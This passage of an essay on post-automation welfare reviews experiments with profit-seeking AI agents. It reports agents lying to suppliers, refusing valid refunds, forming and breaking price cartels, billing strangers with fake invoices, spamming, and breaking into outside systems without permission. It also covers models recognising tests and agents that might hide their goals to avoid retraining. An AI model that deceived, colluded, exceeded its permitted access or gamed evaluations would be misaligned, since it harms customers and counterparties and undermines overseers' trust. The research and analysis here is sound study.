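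Kulveit and colleagues add that redistribution would weaken those voters. States now need citizens to pay taxes, serve in the army and police, and run the administration, which gives citizens influence. If AI does all of this and the state hands out the proceeds, people depend on a state that no longer needs them. A tax that solved the economic problem could therefore make the political problem worse. Universal basic capital might reduce the danger, because people would receive income from their own holdings instead of relying on a yearly government decision, although the government could still change the law.

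*The Intelligence Curse* argues that powerful organisations care about ordinary people because people bring in money or can threaten the organisation's hold on power. AI would remove the first reason and could weaken the second. Competition between states would make this worse, since a state that taxed its AI companies to pay a basic income might fall behind one that didn't. This argument is weaker for a rich state, which could feed people without falling far behind, as a rich agent could.

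Scott Alexander is more optimistic in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*. He thinks it fairly likely that governments will tax the new wealth, because voters who tolerate billionaires now may be less patient with immortal, unemployed ones. He suggests that governments should require AI systems to obey the state over the company that built them, and do so soon, while that is still easy to request.

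### Pensions and disability benefits

Democracies already support many people who produce nothing for sale. Britain began paying pensions in 1909 to people over 70 with low incomes, including women, who could not yet vote in general elections. Disabled people who can't work can't strike either, and many have few savings, but rich democracies pay most of them something. These payments, and the long rise in social spending that Barnett and colleagues describe, are good evidence that a state doesn't stop supporting people as soon as they stop being useful.

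Today's pensions and disability benefits are weaker evidence about a state where nobody is useful. Workers have selfish reasons to support them, since they expect to grow old and might have an accident. The AI firms and wealthy owners who would pay for a basic income might never expect to need it. But in a fully automated democracy nearly every voter would receive it, whereas pensioners today have to persuade working people to support them.

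Even a democracy that keeps paying benefits can let them fall behind wages. In 1980 the British government stopped raising the basic pension in line with earnings and tied it to prices. Pensioners could buy about as much as before, but for the next three decades their pensions generally grew more slowly than wages. In an AI economy, people could survive on benefits tied to prices only if the price index reflected their actual living costs.

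### States that live on oil

Governments that live on oil or minerals come closest to a state that doesn't need its people. Political scientists call them rentier states, and their record of looking after their people is mixed. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and long-serving autocrats ruled both. According to figures from Eibl and Hertog quoted in *The Intelligence Curse*, child mortality in Oman fell from 159 deaths per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109.

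Eibl and Hertog (2024), in *From Rents to Welfare*, argue that rulers of oil states provide generous welfare when they fear rebellion, to win over people who might otherwise join the rebels. Their case study is Oman in the 1960s and 1970s. To see whether the pattern held elsewhere, they statistically compared countries facing subversive threats with similar countries that faced none.

Events in 2011 fit this explanation. As protests spread through the Arab world, King Abdullah of Saudi Arabia announced more than $100 billion of new spending within two months. But Muammar Gaddafi, who also had oil money, tried to crush his opponents by force. Oil revenue can pay for either response, and some research finds that states that depend on it violate their citizens' physical safety more often than other states.

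If fear explains the generosity, AI could remove that fear, because a ruler with constant surveillance and armed drones might detect every plot and defeat every uprising. *The Intelligence Curse* also argues that concessions made out of fear don't last, because a ruler can go back to repression once the danger has passed. Oil rulers at least have reason to educate their people for other work, since the oil will run out, but a ruler whose income came from AI would have no such reason.

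Norway is a more hopeful case. Its oil fund is worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 for each citizen. If the fund kept earning 5% a year above inflation, it could pay each citizen about $15,000 a year forever. Norway was a stable democracy with honest officials before it found oil. Masi and Ricciuti (2019), cited in *The Intelligence Curse*, found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

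Comparisons between oil states have limits, however. A LessWrong reader of *The Intelligence Curse* objected that Norway and the Congo differ in so many ways that comparing them proves very little about institutions. A co-author replied with research arguing that the source of a government's money shapes how it develops. Political scientists also disagree about whether oil harms democracy. Some have found no effect since 1800, while others reply that it appeared around 1980, after governments in developing countries had taken over oil income that foreign companies used to collect.

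The evidence still suggests that the kind of state a country has when the money arrives matters a great deal. A citizen of a well-run democracy has a fairly good chance of being in the same position as Norwegians. But only about 13 percent of the world's people live in liberal democracies, and most of the others would depend on rulers with less reason to look after them.

### People whom no state pays

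Even a generous state usually looks after its own citizens first. Companies in a few countries might own most of the AI, leaving governments elsewhere with little capital to tax. Growiec and colleagues say that full automation would call for a basic income administered globally, which no existing institution could run. They also mention a proposal to make companies pay into a public fund according to their sales in each country. But companies would pay very little in a country where people have no money, because they would sell very little there.

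The worker who moved abroad without savings has the weakest claim. Her home country may have no AI companies to tax, and the country where she lives owes her no benefits. She could ask to become a citizen, but governments often admit immigrants for their work, and her work no longer has any value.

Even years of contributions might not protect a person's pension. Ephram Nestor, a Bulgarian immigrant to the United States, paid into Social Security for 19 years. In 1956 the government deported him because he had belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s, and stopped his pension. The Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1960, ruling that contributions do not give a worker a property right in future benefits.

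## How AI agents given profit goals behave now

People who receive no money from a state would depend on gifts, and we cannot yet observe what AI agents in a fully automated economy would give. But researchers have put today's AI agents in charge of small businesses and asked language models to divide money with strangers. The results are early evidence about whom such agents cheat and what they give away.

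### The shop that gave too much away

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs let an agent run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, an experiment they called Project Vend. The shop was a small fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Anthropic left it to manage the stock, set prices and avoid bankruptcy. Its instructions, which Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, included the sentence "Your task is to generate profits".

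Claudius lost money. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes for a small fraction of their value. The Wall Street Journal later tried a similar agent in its offices, starting it with $1,000. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that this agent ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ruined the business.

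People in both offices got items below cost, but this is poor evidence of altruism. The cheap cubes went to a rich company's employees, who had found out that Claudius gave in when they pushed. A hungry person who didn't know how to ask would have got nothing. Developers train models like Claude to be helpful to whoever is talking to them, and an AI shopkeeper trained this way will probably give most to the pushiest customer.

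The losses also ended as the agent improved. In the second phase, Anthropic used newer models, gave Claudius software for keeping customer records and opened machines in New York and London. The business became profitable. People could still manipulate Claudius, though, and Anthropic wrote that the gap between "capable" and "completely robust" remained wide. If Claudius had sold things cheaply because it wanted to share, better record-keeping should have made little difference.

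### A simulated year of selling drinks

Andon Labs also tests agents in a simulation, where it can give many models the same business to run. The first version mostly revealed incompetence. In one run described in *Vending-Bench* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet couldn't get its goods into the vending machine, looked for a support team that didn't exist and declared the business closed. When the daily fees continued, it sent an emergency email to complain.

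Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the current version of the test, gives an agent $500, a simulated vending machine in San Francisco and a year to make as much money as it can. The agent finds suppliers on the internet, haggles with them by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. Some suppliers try to cheat it, others go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. The agent pays $2 a day for the machine's location, and the test ends early if it fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. According to its instructions, the agent will be judged solely on its "bank account balance" at the end of the year.

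A competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, puts several agents' machines at the same location. The agents can email one another, trade and make agreements, but each gets its own score.

In September 2026, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* compared three new models with earlier ones. Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context when it wrote the statement, or if the model's reasoning shows it made the number up on purpose.

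| Model | Average balance after a year alone | Reported conduct, alone or in competition |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Lied to suppliers, ignored valid refund requests, proposed or joined price cartels in all six competitive games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments, refused most refunds |
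| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected collusion about thirty times |

Opus 5.5's lies were deliberate. In one run, it was paying $1.35 for a soda, and its supplier refused to lower the price to $1.00. It then told a second supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and the second supplier matched that price. In another run, it multiplied each price it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as its previous distributor's prices.

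All these agents had much the same instructions, so the instructions alone can't explain why some lied and others didn't. Opus 4.7 refused all of the hundreds of refund requests it received, while GPT-5.5 refunded every customer and still made more money than Opus 4.7 when the two competed. How developers train the models must account for much of the difference. Developers may also be able to change such behaviour quickly, since Opus 5 joined cartels in every game and its successor never did.

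The most profitable model in the table was also the one that never lied. Five models are too few to establish a pattern, and GPT-6 Sol made 50% more than its more honest predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But the results count against the idea that an agent has to be ruthless to make the most money. They are weaker evidence about generosity, because an agent that refunds a faulty drink is returning money it owes, and none of the reported behaviour involves giving a drink to someone who can't pay.

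### Cartels that fell apart

The competitive games also bear on whether AIs could make and keep an agreement at other people's expense. In a series of games in summer 2026, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran vending machines on the same busy street and wrote to one another under human pseudonyms. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it.

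According to Inc. Russia, Sol proposed that nobody sell a bottle of water, which cost $1.50 to buy, for less than $2.15. Once the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14. Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight, and the next day it matched the lower price. Sol then complained to the simulation's management and demanded that Opus be fined or disqualified, although Sol had broken the agreement first.

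Undercutting an agreed price by one cent could nearly triple an agent's daily profit. Suppose each machine sells 20 bottles a day at $2.15 and makes $13. An agent that drops its price to $2.14 and takes all its rivals' customers sells 60 bottles and makes $38.40, though the gain may last only a day because its rivals can respond the next morning. Over the whole series, Opus broke 11 agreements, Sol two and Kimi one.

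Agents that can't hold a price for a week might also find it hard to keep an agreement to rob people and divide the proceeds, which is mildly reassuring for humans who own property. But these agents had no way to make binding agreements, and management accepted complaints without ever acting on them. Agents with more effective ways of checking on one another might be better at keeping such agreements.

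Other models tried to control their rivals directly. Claude Fable 5 planned to make a competitor a dependent wholesale customer so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* also reports that the model formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations. An earlier model, Opus 4.6, sent competitors to expensive suppliers and denied it months later, according to Futurism. It also sold chocolate bars at a large markup to rivals that had run short, which were in a small way like people with nothing to sell.

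### Breaking rules outside the simulation

Price fixing is a crime in the United States, but there was no risk of arrest in the vending machine simulation. Evidence from real businesses is more worrying because the victims were real.

Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes an experiment in which seven agents, each running on a different model, were told to make as much money as possible with $300, an unlocked computer and 72 hours. The agent running on Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that its email providers blocked it. It then switched to invoices, billing strangers more than $12,000 for work it had never done. The agent running on Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' addresses from an online forum and sent them spam.

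The seven agents earned nothing. They spent about $360 on purchases and $2,800 on computing, and one slept for more than 40 hours in a row. The company cancelled the invoices immediately and closed the email accounts. The experiment ran only one agent per model for three days, which is too little data to rank the models. But it shows that an agent told to make money may try something close to fraud, even when it is dealing with real people and no one has suggested doing so.

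Agents also break rules when pursuing goals other than profit. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) notes several cases in 2026 in which laboratories' agents, instructed only to complete a security test, entered outside systems without permission. The agents gave too little weight to the limits on how they should complete the task. An agent that treated property law the same way would stop respecting a pensioner's ownership of shares once it interfered with the agent's goal.

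These agents still fall short of maximising profit. *AutoVend* (2026) gave five language-model agents a network of vending machines to run, where every restocking visit cost money. Four of the five did worse than a simple program that ordered stock by fixed rules. So when an agent seems generous, by paying too much or giving a discount, the most likely explanation is often incompetence, which developers are working hard to remove.

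### What training for sales does to honesty

In most of these experiments, the researchers only gave instructions to a model that its developers had already trained. Training is more likely than instructions to change an agent's values.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to outcompete rivals in winning over simulated customers, voters or social media users. They then measured how much more often the models misled people after this training.

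| Goal | Gain | What rose with it |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% | Deceptive marketing, by 14.0% |
| Votes | 4.9% | Disinformation by 22.3%, populist rhetoric by 12.5% |
| Engagement on social media | 7.5% | Disinformation by 188.6%, promotion of harmful behaviour by 16.3% |

The 188.6 percent figure is a relative increase, so it doesn't show how common the disinformation was. It could mean a rise from 1 post in 100 to about 3, or from 20 in 100 to about 58. The gains and the harms also came from simulated audiences, and real customers might notice false claims more often or punish them more.

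El and Zou's most important finding here is that the models misled people even when explicitly instructed to stay truthful. A model in Vending-Bench that invents a quote is still pursuing the goal it was given, but these models had learned a habit in training that was strong enough to override an instruction. If training for sales can weaken honesty in this way, it might also weaken concern for people who can't pay. The agent might then only partly obey an owner who later told it to be kind to them.

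A model could have a habit of exaggerating without wanting sales for their own sake, just as a salesman who stretches the truth at work may have no interest in money at home. The experiment also measured how the models treated the people they were trying to win over, and it didn't include anyone with no money, no vote and no social media account.

### Dividing money with a stranger

Economists use the dictator game to measure generosity towards people who can offer nothing. One player receives some money and decides how much to give to another, who can't refuse or retaliate. *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) explains that the game is attractive because a gift to a powerless recipient can't be a bargaining move. The study gave language models descriptions of dictator games from experiments on humans. It varied the instructions about the model's role and also reworded the task in neutral ways,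 to check whether a model's choices were consistent.

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), each model has 100 points and its partner starts with zero, so the partner is roughly in the position of a person who owns nothing. The researchers also used the ultimatum game, where the partner can reject an offer and leave both players with nothing. Comparing the two games helps separate kindness from caution. A model that gave 40 points to a partner who could reject the offer and none to one who couldn't would only be protecting its own share.

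Instructions clearly influence how much a model gives. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which a model divides $100 under three nearly identical sets of instructions, which call it "a decision maker", "a generous decision maker" or "a selfish decision maker". If a single word is enough to change the gift, the owner of a freight company could stop its agent from being generous by editing one line of its instructions.

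Mood can also change how much models give. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), models divided sums of $5 to $15, sometimes after researchers had induced something like sadness in them. Models that reason at length before answering gave more when "sad" than when neutral, as people tend to. The effect was weaker and less consistent in models that answer straight away.

In these games the recipient is usually just "another player" or "another participant". The prompts don't mention whether the other player is hungry, how the money would help or whether the player would survive without it. A model that gives half may be following a rule about fair division that would apply equally if the recipient were a millionaire. Its training data also probably included many accounts of the dictator game, so it may be giving the same answer as the people in those accounts.

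If models were as generous with real wealth as they are in these games, even small gifts could eventually support everyone. The smallest gift in a $100 game played in whole dollars is 1 percent, and supporting everyone would take only 0.66 percent of world output once it had grown a hundredfold. In a $15 game the smallest gift is 6.7 percent, slightly more than the share needed at ten times today's output. But a model loses nothing by giving away play money. It couldn't have spent the $100 on computing power, and its developers won't replace it for being $40 poorer.

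### Orders, games and final values

Most of these experiments measure what an agent does when told to make money, not what it wants for its own sake. Someone who judged a woman only by how she bankrupts her nephew at Monopoly could badly underestimate how much she cares about him. Likewise, an agent that refuses a refund in Vending-Bench might be playing a game in which only the bank balance counts.

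The agents often detect that they are in a game. Inc. Russia reports that Andon Labs' researchers acknowledged this, and that they regard their findings as individual observations, too anecdotal for firm comparisons between models. Lukas Petersson, one of the company's founders, still doesn't think anyone should dismiss the results. He argues that people generally know the difference between a game and real life, but nobody has shown that current models can distinguish the two. Qwen sent invoices to real strangers, which supports his caution.

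One recent model even recognised which test it was taking. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report on a later Andon Labs result, Claude Fable 5.2 recalled details of the research paper behind Vending-Bench, including how the simulation calculates sales. It suspected a set-up when a supplier went out of business, and it treated customers' complaints as test questions. It placed only small orders, so it missed the wholesale discounts and came twelfth. An agent this suspicious might behave better than usual because it thinks it is being marked, or worse because it thinks no real person will be hurt.

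Vending-Bench also doesn't test what an agent would do with its profit, a choice that would reveal its motive. When the year ends, Andon Labs records the balance and the money disappears. In the real shops, any surplus would belong to the owner. Human owners can also switch today's agents off, and courts can hold those owners responsible. It would be harder to test safely how the same agents would act without either restraint.

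### A test that could tell the agents apart

A better experiment than Vending-Bench would let an agent run a real business for a year and then change its situation in ways that would distinguish the three kinds of profit-maximising agent.

| Change after the first year | Wants profit for its own sake | Follows its owner's orders | Earns money for another project |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner cancels the profit goal and asks it to give the stock to a food bank | Stalls, or hides some of the stock | Gives the stock away | Stalls, unless it also cares about hungry people |
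| It receives $10,000 to use as it likes | Invests the money | Asks what the owner wants, or returns it | Invests it or spends it on the project |
| It may keep or spend the $10,000 but can no longer invest it | Keeps the money | Asks, or returns it | Spends it on the project |

The last change is necessary because a patient agent with a project might otherwise invest the $10,000 and buy more equipment later. If the agent can't invest, saving doesn't help the project, and only an agent that wants to have money would keep it.

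To measure altruism, the researchers could give the agent a chance at each stage to buy a month's groceries for a family abroad who would never learn where the food came from. Varying the price from $1 to $1,000 would show roughly how much the agent cared. Repeating the offer with a family that could post a good review of the shop would show how much of its giving was advertising. The money should come from a budget the agent has a use for, such as the one for its own computing time, so that it gives something up when it pays for the groceries.

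The experiment could give a misleading result if the agent recognised it as a test. An agent that wanted profit for its own sake, and expected its developers to retrain it for refusing, would have reason to hand over the stock and wait for a better opportunity. Suppose half of all agents follow orders and half want profit for its own sake, and 90 percent of the second group recognise the test and give the stock away to hide their goal. An agent that gives the stock away then has only a 53 percent chance of being one that follows orders, up from 50 percent before the test. If only 20 percent recognise it, the chance rises to 83 percent. A refusal would be much more informative, because an agent that follows orders has little reason to refuse.

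Real customers and real money would make the experiment harder for agents to recognise, though Fable 5.2's performance suggests that future agents will be suspicious anyway. Researchers would also have to repeat the test with each new version of a model. GPT-6 Astra never lied to a supplier, but GPT-6 Sol did, and a business could have switched from Astra to Sol to save money on computing.
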